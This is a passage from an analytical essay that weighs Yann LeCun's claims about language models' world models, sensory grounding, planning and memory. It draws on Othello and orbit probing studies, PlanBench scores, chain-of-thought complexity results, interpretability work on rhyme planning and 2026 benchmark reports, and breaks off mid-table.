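These results agree with the earlier work on Othello better than the headline suggests. The network trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues had analysed, passed nearly perfectly. The network that failed was trained on games from human championships. Li and colleagues' probes had already made many more errors on that network, at least 9.4% compared with 1.7% on the one trained on random games.

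Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity. The network trained on varied traffic had about 14 times as much data as the one trained on shortest routes, but did slightly worse with detours. Random walks and random games include situations that a sensible driver or a good player would never reach, so a network trained on them learns what is possible there. Most human writing has a purpose, as a taxi ride does, but it covers far more than one task, so it is hard to say which of these networks a language model resembles more.

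Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it judged further clues the same way under both sets in only 21% of cases. The best model did so in 53%. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and one inconsistent judgement was again enough to fail a case, but these scores are still strikingly low for a puzzle with only six possible seatings.

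### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Newton explained why with a law that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to make predictions like Kepler's would discover Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

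They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Under Newton's law the force is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had built its predictions on Newtonian mechanics, it should have learned this quickly from a few examples. Its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted them, and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

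A weakness of the test is that a planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions alone don't reveal the mass. To try to correct for this, the researchers gave the network two examples of the correct force from each test orbit, leaving only the effect of distance to work out. They also ran a version in which both bodies had similar masses. The network still didn't recover the law.

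They also ran a smaller test on three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that they were forces, and had to predict the rest. The predictions were again mostly poor. All three models can reproduce Newton's law, so they failed to recognise where it applied.

The same paper also studied Othello, and found that networks trained on 20 million games did not rely on a representation of the board when learning new tasks from a few examples. They tended to treat different boards as the same if the legal moves were the same. This need not contradict the earlier results, since a network can use an accurate representation of the board to choose moves without using it to learn something else. Some of the earlier training did transfer to a new task. After further training, a transformer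 that had already learned the game could tell which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without the earlier training.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the orbit result to how positions were converted into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the tokens for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned which positions were close together. They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data to stop errors from accumulating.

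Even then the network didn't learn Newton's law. When it could use the previous 100 positions, its activations contained the parameters of an ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two positions, the forces appeared with an R² of 0.999. The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, so training for prediction didn't favor learning the force. Liu and colleagues' problem was easier than Vafa's, because the sun had the same mass in every orbit, and their probes don't show that the network used the forces. But their experiments do show that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces, and that the failure depends on the design of the network and its data.

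### LeCun's argument about tokens

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, argues that LeCun has confused a language model's interface with its representation. LeCun says that language models predict tokens instead of states of the world. Dubois replies that tokens are only the model's input and output, and that the world model is in the activations between them. The paper's main evidence is Othello-GPT, which receives and produces only moves but represents the board internally.

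Dubois also argues formally that a language model is a special case of a world model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the result is the text with that token added. This is true but proves very little, since a program that chooses tokens at random fits the definition equally well. The only "world" in the definition is the text itself. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that everything interesting is in how the model chooses the token.

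The argument about interfaces is much better. It shows that the form of a model's output is not evidence that the model lacks a world model, and Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to that inference. But Dubois doesn't discuss either of Vafa's studies, which criticise the representation itself. A probe could find the current intersection in the taxi network's activations nine times out of ten, but the network still had no coherent map. Planning requires predicting which states follow from which actions, and such a probe doesn't test that. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) makes a similar point in its review of the evidence, describing transformers as often "reactive rather than truly predictive".

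The orbit experiments also show that encoding positions as tokens can damage a model's internal representation. Liu and colleagues got better predictions when they replaced tokens with continuous coordinates, which fits LeCun's view that a finite list of tokens suits language better than physical quantities. Dubois accepts that current language models fall short of the kind of world model LeCun wants but, unlike LeCun, thinks gradual changes to them can produce one.

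LeCun's premise is therefore false if it means that language models have no world models at all. His milder claim, that their world models are primitive, is harder to judge. A network's model of its domain can be nearly complete, as with the Othello board, or it can work on familiar routes and fail after a wrong turn. Even a nearly complete model may not carry over to a new task. However, the networks that failed most clearly had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on a single kind of data. The tests of general-purpose language models were smaller and used models that are now at least a year old, so they don't show how coherent the world models of the best systems of late 2026 are, or whether those systems use them to plan ahead.

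## The claim that text cannot teach how the physical world works

Even if training on text produces a world model, LeCun thinks text contains too little information to produce a good one. He compares the data used to train a language model with the data that reaches a small child through the eyes. He also argues that next-token prediction works for words but not for the much richer data of the senses. His case needs both arguments, because if the lack of sensory data were the only obstacle, developers could train the same kind of model on video as well as text. The leading models already accept images.

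### A child's eyes and a model's text

In his Harvard slides of March 2024, LeCun estimated that a language model's training text came to 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that two million optic nerve fibres carry about ten bytes a second each:

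16,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 2,000,000 × 10 bytes/s ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has therefore received more than 50 times as much data as the model, and passed the model's total after about 300 waking hours. LeCun concluded in a post, reproduced in Tho Le's *Model Distillation* (2025), that text is "too low bandwidth and too scarce a modality" to teach how the world works.

LeCun has since dropped the factor of 50. In his debate with Adam Brown in December 2025, according to The Decoder, he said that a child and the largest models each take in about 10¹⁴ bytes of data. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports the same figures from a talk in July 2026. The Decoder's account of the inputs has two apparent errors. It gives the training text as 30 trillion words and the reading time as half a million years, but that reading time fits 30 trillion tokens. It also gives the optic nerve's rate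 as the old figure of 20 megabytes a second, which would still produce 10¹⁵ bytes, whereas the new total requires about two megabytes a second.

| | March 2024 slides | December 2025, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10¹³ tokens | 3 × 10¹³ tokens |
| Text at 2 bytes per token | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 6 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Optic nerve, both eyes | 20 million bytes/s | 2 million bytes/s |
| Vision over 16,000 hours | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
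| Vision divided by text | 58 | 2 |

The growth of training sets explains a factor of three, and a lower estimate of how much data a nerve fibre carries explains the other factor of ten. LeCun used to argue that a child gets far more data than a language model. He still reaches the same conclusion, but now argues that from about the same amount of data, a child learns about gravity and the permanence of objects within months, while language models struggle with basic physical tasks. This is a claim about the kind of data or about the learner, and the byte count now offers little support for it.

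### From bytes to knowledge

By this calculation, a child who stared at a blank wall for four years would receive as many bytes as one who explored a house. Most visual data is redundant, because each moment looks almost the same as the one before. LeCun answers, in the post that Le copied, that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. He is right that a system can learn by prediction only if some parts of the data can be predicted from others. But redundancy also makes the number of bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

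Experiments also suggest that models learn different amounts from a byte of video and a byte of text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), of which LeCun is a senior author, found that models trained on text and images together need significantly more data for vision than for language. Some learning needs very little data of either kind. Scientific American describes a model that learned to match words with images from 61 hours of video recorded by a camera on one child's head, about 0.4% of LeCun's 16,000 hours. Matching words with images falls far short of understanding physics, however.

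Text also differs from raw sensation because people have already found many of the patterns in what they observed and written them down. Someone can watch objects fall for a lifetime without discovering Newton's law, but can read it in one line. LeCun told Manyika that intelligence depends on finding representations that leave out unpredictable details, such as the ideal gas law, which leaves out the motion of individual molecules. By that standard, text ought to be excellent training material. Tong and colleagues criticize text as "a lossy compression of reality", but LeCun's own method is also designed to discard detail.

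The better objection is that text leaves out basic physical knowledge, because people rarely write down what every reader already knows, such as how a wet plate feels as it starts to slip. LeCun makes the more general point in his slides that most human and animal knowledge is not verbal.

### What people born blind know about appearance

People blind from birth provide a partial test of how much language can convey. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 of them with two groups of sighted people. Their knowledge was broadly similar, but *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* points out notable differences. Blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In an earlier study, most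 blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

Blind people's knowledge of the visual world goes beyond memorised facts. In a study summarised by the National Eye Institute (2021), people born blind understood, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults give virtually indistinguishable answers when asked how similar in meaning visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are.

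These results count against the byte calculation, in which a blind child receives nothing through the eyes. But they don't show that text alone is enough, because a blind child still touches, hears and moves through the world, and can use that experience to interpret what other people say. A model trained only on text has no such experience.

### What text-trained models know about the senses

The most direct evidence comes from tests of language models, and it supports a weaker version of LeCun's claim. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human and model knowledge of concepts. It found that models could learn about emotion and some other domains from language alone, but that their knowledge of sensation and movement was poor. Newer models still have some gaps of this kind. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments on 21 language models in which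 people had originally listed the properties of concepts. It found a large and consistent difference in how people and models ground abstract concepts in experience.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well training on text prepares a model for vision. The team trained language models of up to 13 billion parameters on text alone, connected each to a separate network that encodes images, and gave the pair a fairly small amount of further training on pictures. More pretraining text generally led to better answers about pictures. The team also trained 16 models on one type of text each. The models that did best on the tests that depended most on vision were trained on either reasoning-heavy material, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or descriptive material, such as writing about art and food.

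Text describing the visual world was crucial, but a small amount provided most of the benefit. Reasoning-heavy text kept improving visual reasoning as its share of the training data grew. Perception depended more on the image encoder and the later training with pictures. A model can therefore learn from text much of what it needs to reason about a scene, but it still needs images to perceive one. Most of these tests used still pictures, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can predict what will happen when somebody acts.

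### Why words are easier to predict than video

LeCun's second argument is that the way language models predict text does not work for video. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can express its uncertainty about the next token as 32,000 probabilities. Doing the same for video would require a probability for every possible frame. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 possible values for each of three colours in each pixel, has 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible versions, a number with more than 360,000 digits. LeCun told Manyika that a probability distribution over all possible video frames is "mathematically intractable".

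The number of possible video frames can't by itself explain why video is hard to predict. The number of possible 200-token paragraphs has more than 900 digits, but a language model doesn't need to list them all because it picks one token at a time. Developers can do the same with video by cutting each frame into squares and turning the squares into tokens. LeCun calls this an attempt to "tokenize the world" and says it doesn't work that well, because too many details of the next frame can't be predicted from the previous ones.

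A simple predictor handles such uncertainty badly. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a network must output a single next frame, y′, with the smallest average squared error from the true frame, y. The best answer is the mean:

y′ = E[y]

The mean of the two possible frames shows a faint ball on each side. LeCun describes this blurry average in his talks. It can't be a correct prediction, because only one of the two frames will occur.

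Diffusion models avoid the blur without writing out a distribution. In the version that Tong and colleagues used, training starts with a clean frame z₀ and random noise ε and mixes them:

z_t = (1 − t)·ε + t·z₀

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the clean frame. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and takes 25 small steps in the predicted direction. Different noise can lead to different frames, so the ball may go left in one run and right in another. LeCun's premise about explicit distributions is true, but it doesn't imply that a model can't generate plausible futures, because a model can draw a sample without listing all the possibilities.

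Some AI systems now generate virtual worlds. Quartz describes Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which creates photorealistic worlds where AI agents can learn by trial and error, and World Labs' Marble, which generates 3D environments from written prompts. LeCun's 2024 slides included a picture from Emu, Meta's own image generator, although a later slide said that generative architectures "DO NOT work for images". He evidently meant that they don't learn how the world works, since they do produce pictures. That claim is harder to refute, because a video can look right while its physics is wrong, just as the taxi network gave good directions from an incoherent map. LeCun's proposed alternative, JEPA, predicts abstract representations instead of pixels.

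### One model for text and video

*Beyond Language Modeling* tests much of this dispute in a single system. Tong and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on text, images and video, using next-token prediction for the text and diffusion for the visual data. Adding unlabelled video hardly changed how well the model predicted text. It did slightly better than a text-only model on one collection of text and slightly worse on another. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved the images the model generated, partly because the image tests used written prompts.

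The researchers then tested whether the model could predict the results of actions. It received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as ordinary text, and had to generate the next view. To plan a route, a search program tried sequences of up to eight movements on the model and looked for one whose predicted final view matched a picture of the goal. A model trained on equal amounts of navigation data and general video planned better than one trained on twice as much navigation data. In another experiment, which kept the total amount of training data fixed, about 1% navigation data was enough for competitive results.

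This is a world model in LeCun's sense. It came mostly from general training, without components designed specifically for actions. Video helped more than any other addition, which supports his view that models learn things from video that they don't learn from text. The result also supports his preference for abstract representations. The model predicted frames as encoded by an existing image encoder, and encoders that capture an image's meaning gave better results than encoders designed mainly to compress it.

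But the result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's advice to abandon generative models. In July 2026 he said that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). Few people would disagree if he means models trained only on text. The model in his own paper shows that next-token prediction can be part of a system that handles video, although a short navigation task is much easier than running a factory or a kitchen.

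### Robots, cars and cats

LeCun's everyday evidence is Moravec's paradox, the observation, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, that things that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. He gives three examples in his slides: a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table at the first attempt, and a house cat can plan complex actions. In July 2026 he was still pointing out that there were no domestic robots and no level-five self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person can.

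Driving is now the weakest of LeCun's examples. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020. Its cars operate only in areas the company has prepared for, so they fall short of level five, and they needed far more than the teenager's 20 hours of practice. But self-driving cars learn mainly from cameras and other sensors, so a lack of sensory data can't be what makes them slow learners. The example shows that current machine learning is inefficient in general, which is the point LeCun used it to make in 2024. The teenager also starts with 17 years of experience of moving objects, so the 20 hours understate how much experience a person needs to learn to drive.

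Household robots are better evidence for his view. Many developers build robot controllers by taking a language model that can process images and training it further to output movements. At Davos in January 2026, LeCun argued that this approach is fundamentally inadequate, according to Stellar Moments' *Why Humanoid Robots Have No Idea How to Be Smart* (2026). Nvidia's Jim Fan makes a similar complaint in OddsArena's *Why Robots Are Ditching Language-First Models for World Action Models*, saying that these systems are good at nouns but not at physics and verbs. One robot could move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, which required it to recognise her but took very little physical skill. The alternative described there is to train robots on video to predict how the world will change. This is consistent with LeCun's view that language is the wrong foundation for a robot, but it doesn't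 settle whether the replacement should be generative.

LeCun ranks current AI below a cat, but Moravec's paradox implies that machines don't acquire abilities in the order that evolution produced them. A system can prove theorems and still be unable to catch a mouse, so its clumsiness is weak evidence of what it can do in mathematics or software. Physical skill may also be unnecessary for danger, because a system that can't load a dishwasher may still be able to do harm through computers alone.

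## The claim that language models cannot reason or plan

A language model could have a good world model and still be unable to plan, because planning also requires using the world model to compare possible actions. In his Harvard slides, LeCun compares language models to Wernicke's and Broca's areas, which handle language in the brain, and asks what performs the function of the prefrontal cortex, which people use to plan. He argues that a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, then commits to that token without searching over alternatives or predicting where they would lead.

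### Fixed computation and the chain of thought

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so when the answer to a question is a single word, an extremely hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. LeCun concludes from this that language models have "weak representational power" and do not really reason.

Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, supports him for models that answer immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, review proofs that such a transformer can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Simulating a finite-state machine, which reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after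 each, is probably outside the class. Following five cups while somebody swaps them is a task of this kind. Each position depends on the one before, so the number of dependent steps grows with the number of swaps, but the number of layers doesn't. (The "probably" is there because the result rests on a standard conjecture that nobody has proved.)

A chain of thought removes this limit. The model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back with the rest of the text and continues from there, so the number of steps it can do in sequence grows with the length of what it writes. For an input of n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve by producing t(n) tokens before it answers. They prove that

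TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within a given number of steps, and SPACE is the set it can solve within a given amount of memory, both ignoring constant factors. The left half, which matters most here, means that any problem a Turing machine can solve in t steps can be solved by some transformer that writes about t tokens.

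| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory, so the gain is small |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. The proof of the left half also assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of steps would often be impractical for a large model. General planning problems are harder still and almost certainly lie outside P, but that limits every efficient planner, including any LeCun might build.

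LeCun is therefore right about the computation per token and wrong if he means that it limits the computation per answer.

### How models learned to use the extra steps

For several years, language models made poor use of this freedom. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the details secret, but Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues guessed in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) that reinforcement learning had taught the model which steps in a chain of thought tend to lead to correct answers. They also thought the model might explore several continuations before choosing one. They compared it to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves on the board.

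Developers can also put the search outside the model. One program prompts a language model for a plan, another checks the plan, and the errors go back to the model for a new attempt. Valmeekam and colleagues had already used such a loop to solve 82% of a set of planning problems that the models of the time mostly failed to solve on their own.

LeCun told Manyika that systems like these are no longer pure language models. The Valmeekam group partly agrees, since it calls o1 a "large reasoning model" and considers it a fundamentally different kind of system. This reply is less convincing for open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can inspect. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, is an ordinary transformer that has had further training and writes one token at a time.

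His complaint that searching through tokens is primitive has more merit. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), QwQ-32B typically writes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve one puzzle about a few blocks when the puzzle uses unfamiliar names. A conventional planning program solves the same sort of puzzle in a fraction of a second.

### PlanBench

Those puzzles come from PlanBench, a set of tests that LeCun cites on a slide headed "no planning!" Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench because earlier tests used everyday tasks, which made it hard to tell planning from remembering. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) takes most of its examples from Blocksworld, a classic problem in which one hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and can't move a block with another on top. The model reads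 the rules, the starting position and the goal, and has to list the moves. A program then checks whether the plan works.

In one example, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, unnecessarily moved the red block there too, and then put the orange block on the red one. The plan took six steps when four would have been enough, but it counted as correct because it was valid.

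The researchers also made obfuscated versions, which replace the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings. Picking up a block might be called "attack", for example. A conventional planner works equally well on these versions because the rules are the same, but a model that relies on training text about stacking blocks should do much worse.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld (misleading words) |
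|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT-3 | 6.8% | – |
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 97.0% |

The early scores were good evidence for LeCun. Another PlanBench test addresses his claim even more directly, because the model has to predict the state that a given sequence of moves would produce. GPT-4 got 31.8% of these right and InstructGPT-3 got 0.6%. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a later experiment in which GPT-4 was told how to translate the misleading words back into ordinary ones. It still solved only 10% of the obfuscated problems.

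The same paper reported o1-preview's jump, along with several weaknesses. When random strings replaced the misleading words, o1-preview's score fell to 37.3%. On 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 moves, it scored 23.6% even with the ordinary names. When the researchers gave it goals that no plan could reach, it identified them as impossible in 27% of cases and wrote a complete but invalid plan in 54%. It also cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

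The last two rows of the table come from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which was revised in May 2026 to include newer models. These scores are based on three runs of 50 problems each, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-5.4 did surprisingly poorly, scoring below o1-preview's result from 2024. OpenAI's newer models can run with more or less reasoning, which may account for some of the difference. When GPT-5.4 instead translated each problem into a formal planning language and passed it to a conventional planner, the combined system solved every problem.

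### Against the best conventional planners

PlanBench's original problems are small, with at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new and much harder problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the planner Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

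With random strings for names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. In four of the eight domains, its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the problem anyway, for example by identifying Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names, so recognition can't explain most of its success. But it was clearly worse than the planner Scorpion Maidu in some domains, including Sokoban, where it solved 14 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

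Language models can solve some planning problems without comparing alternative plans. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems with a well-known shortcut, which is to put every block on the table and build the goal from there. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on a harder task, finding the shortest plan. It found optimal plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while conventional planners given 60 seconds failed at about 25. The researchers also found evidence in its reasoning that it simulated the moves step by step.

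The model solved about 58% of the problems in this set and found the shortest plan for only 21%, although the paper's summary describes its plans as almost perfectly optimal. When each tower contained two goal blocks, so that the model had to consider how moving one would affect the other, it found the shortest plan for only 10% of problems. Bohnet and colleagues think the model has learned an efficient procedure for the simpler arrangement and uses a wasteful one when that procedure doesn't apply.

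These results contradict LeCun's claim that language models can't predict the consequences of actions, at least when the rules are in the prompt. They are weaker evidence about whether the models compare many possible plans, as a conventional planner does, but a person who knows a good method for rearranging blocks doesn't do that either.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model can also look ahead without writing down any reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found an example when they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The first line of a couplet was about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model finished the second line with "a starving rabbit".

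TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that Anthropic's researchers found internal activity representing possible rhymes as early as the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model then wrote a line that led to "rabbit". Anthropic says its researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought, which would have meant looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

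To test whether this activity caused the line, the researchers changed the activity. Maxim AI's *Tracing the Thoughts of Claude* reports that when they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in a different rhyme, "habit". When they inserted an unrelated concept, the model wrote towards that concept instead. Like the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board, these interventions give stronger evidence than a probe alone.

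*What's the plan?* (2026) tested the same idea with simpler methods on 23 open-weight models, the smallest with a billion parameters. Altering a model's activations changed both the rhyme and the words that led up to it. Similarly, a model that is going to answer a question with "elephant" has to write "an" first, and changing the planned noun also affected the choice of article.

A language model can thus think more than one token ahead even though it produces one token at a time. LeCun told Fridman that people decide what they want to express before they choose the words. Language models also do this on a small scale. But the plan covers a single line and has one fixed requirement, the rhyme, so it doesn't show that a model can organise a month of work.

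### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics provides much harder tests. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central problems in the same field, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture only the year before. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later.

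In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. LeCun's Harvard slides of March 2024 had listed mathematics, reasoning and planning among the things that language models are not good for.

The proofs refute LeCun's claim of January 2024 that language models only regurgitate public data, because no public proofs existed for the models to copy. They are also evidence against the claim that any reasoning these models do is primitive, because proving a difficult theorem requires choosing intermediate goals, abandoning approaches that fail and keeping a long chain of dependent steps free of errors.

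But mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of system. The rules of logic determine what follows from each step, so the system doesn't have to learn how its world behaves. A computer can also check the result, which gives developers a reliable reward for reinforcement learning and lets the system try again as many times as needed.

### LeCun's exception for mathematics and software

LeCun allowed for this kind of success shortly before the first of these proofs. On 12 October 2026, at a discussion of industrial AI in Seoul, he said that current AI only replays humanity's accumulated knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. According to 박, he added that AI which depends on what it has learned does not understand the real world well enough. He called for a completely new kind of system that predicts what to do next, so that robots can perform actions they have not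 been trained for.

LeCun's exception for mathematics and programming fits a distinction he has made for years between symbols and the physical world. In those fields, everything that matters can be written down, whereas a robot has to deal with friction, objects it can't see, and people who get in the way. Proofs and programs also consist of tokens from a finite list, the kind of data for which he accepts that prediction works.

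It does not fit his explanation of why language models can't reason. He blamed the architecture, which does a fixed amount of computation per token and commits to one token after another. But the architecture is the same for every subject, so if it prevented reasoning, it would also prevent reasoning about prime numbers. He also can't easily dismiss mathematics as a matter of language, since he gave Fridman a mathematical idea as his example of thought that does not depend on language.

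So the exception means LeCun has to give up the general claim that autoregressive language models cannot reason or plan. He can keep a narrower claim, that they reason badly about things that text and formal rules don't capture. The narrower claim still supports his premise about capability, since human-level intelligence includes dealing with the physical world, but it gives much less reassurance about what these systems can do on a computer.

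Tests of planning in physical settings give the narrower claim some support. *Plan-Bench* (2026), unrelated to the similarly named Arizona benchmark, tested 28 models that process both images and text on 699 problems about spaces, events and tasks for robots. The best model answered 75.0% correctly. The models were misled by false cues in the evidence, and they sometimes reasoned from things that weren't there. Larger models generally did better, and extra reasoning helped most with multi-step planning. The models only had to choose a plan, so the test doesn't cover the difficulty of carrying it out with a mechanical hand.

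### A game with five numbers

Other evidence for LeCun comes from tasks that don't involve the physical world. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* compares the language models that lost track of the state in a game called FLUX with what it calls a world-model agent. The researchers invented the game so that no model could have read about it. Two players take turns doubling or halving one of the numbers in a row that starts as 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. Halving rounds down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker tries to reduce the row to a single number, and the Amplifier tries to push the total above 20. If neither has won by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain. Otherwise, the Amplifier wins.

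The agent won about 79% of its games against the language models, which won about 11%. Invalid moves accounted for the rest. The models forgot the running total, referred to numbers that had disappeared, and missed wins two turns away. The paper calls this a case study and warns that a single environment can't establish a general difference between the two kinds of system.

There are further reasons for caution. The language models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were well behind the best models of 2026. They had no practice at the game, whereas the agent had trained on 30,000 rounds. The agent did not plan in LeCun's sense. It learned by trial and error which move worked best in each position, then looked up its moves in a table. When the agent played the Shrinker, a simple program that looked one move ahead beat it every time. Playing the same side as that program, the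 language models beat the agent in 10% to 16% of games, about as often as random moves did.

The language models did very badly, but the experiment also shows a way around the problem. A language model turned the written rules into the simulator on which the agent trained. A model that can write and run programs could build such a simulator itself and search it for good moves, much as GPT-5.4 passed its block problems to a planner.

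### Work without an answer key

More recent and more telling evidence comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

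On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. This seems to closely match LeCun's description of systems that replay what people already know. A system that relies on its first attempt isn't comparing alternatives, even if it could.

But this is office work, done with text, numbers and code, so the distinction between symbols and the physical world doesn't explain the failure. A better explanation is that nobody can check a research report automatically. Software can check a proof or run a program's tests, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts at either. Collecting people's judgements of whether a finding is important is slow and expensive. Using models as judges would be cheaper, but Epoch found that they preferred their own output to better work by humans.

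## The claim that language models have no persistent memory

Developers fix a language model's parameters, also called weights, before releasing it, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A new researcher whose first report was heavily criticized would probably write a better second one, but a model would start its second report with the same abilities it had for the first. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

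LeCun says persistent memory is one of four things language models lack, and AMI Labs aims to build systems that have it, according to Smith (2025). But AI agents already work from notes they wrote in earlier sessions, so whether he is right depends on whether such notes count as memory.

### Four kinds of memory

| Kind of memory | Where the information is | How long it lasts | What changes it |
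|---|---|---|---|
| Trained knowledge | The model's weights | Until developers retrain the model | Training before release |
| Context window | The text the model can read at once | Until the session ends or the window fills up | Every token the model reads or writes |
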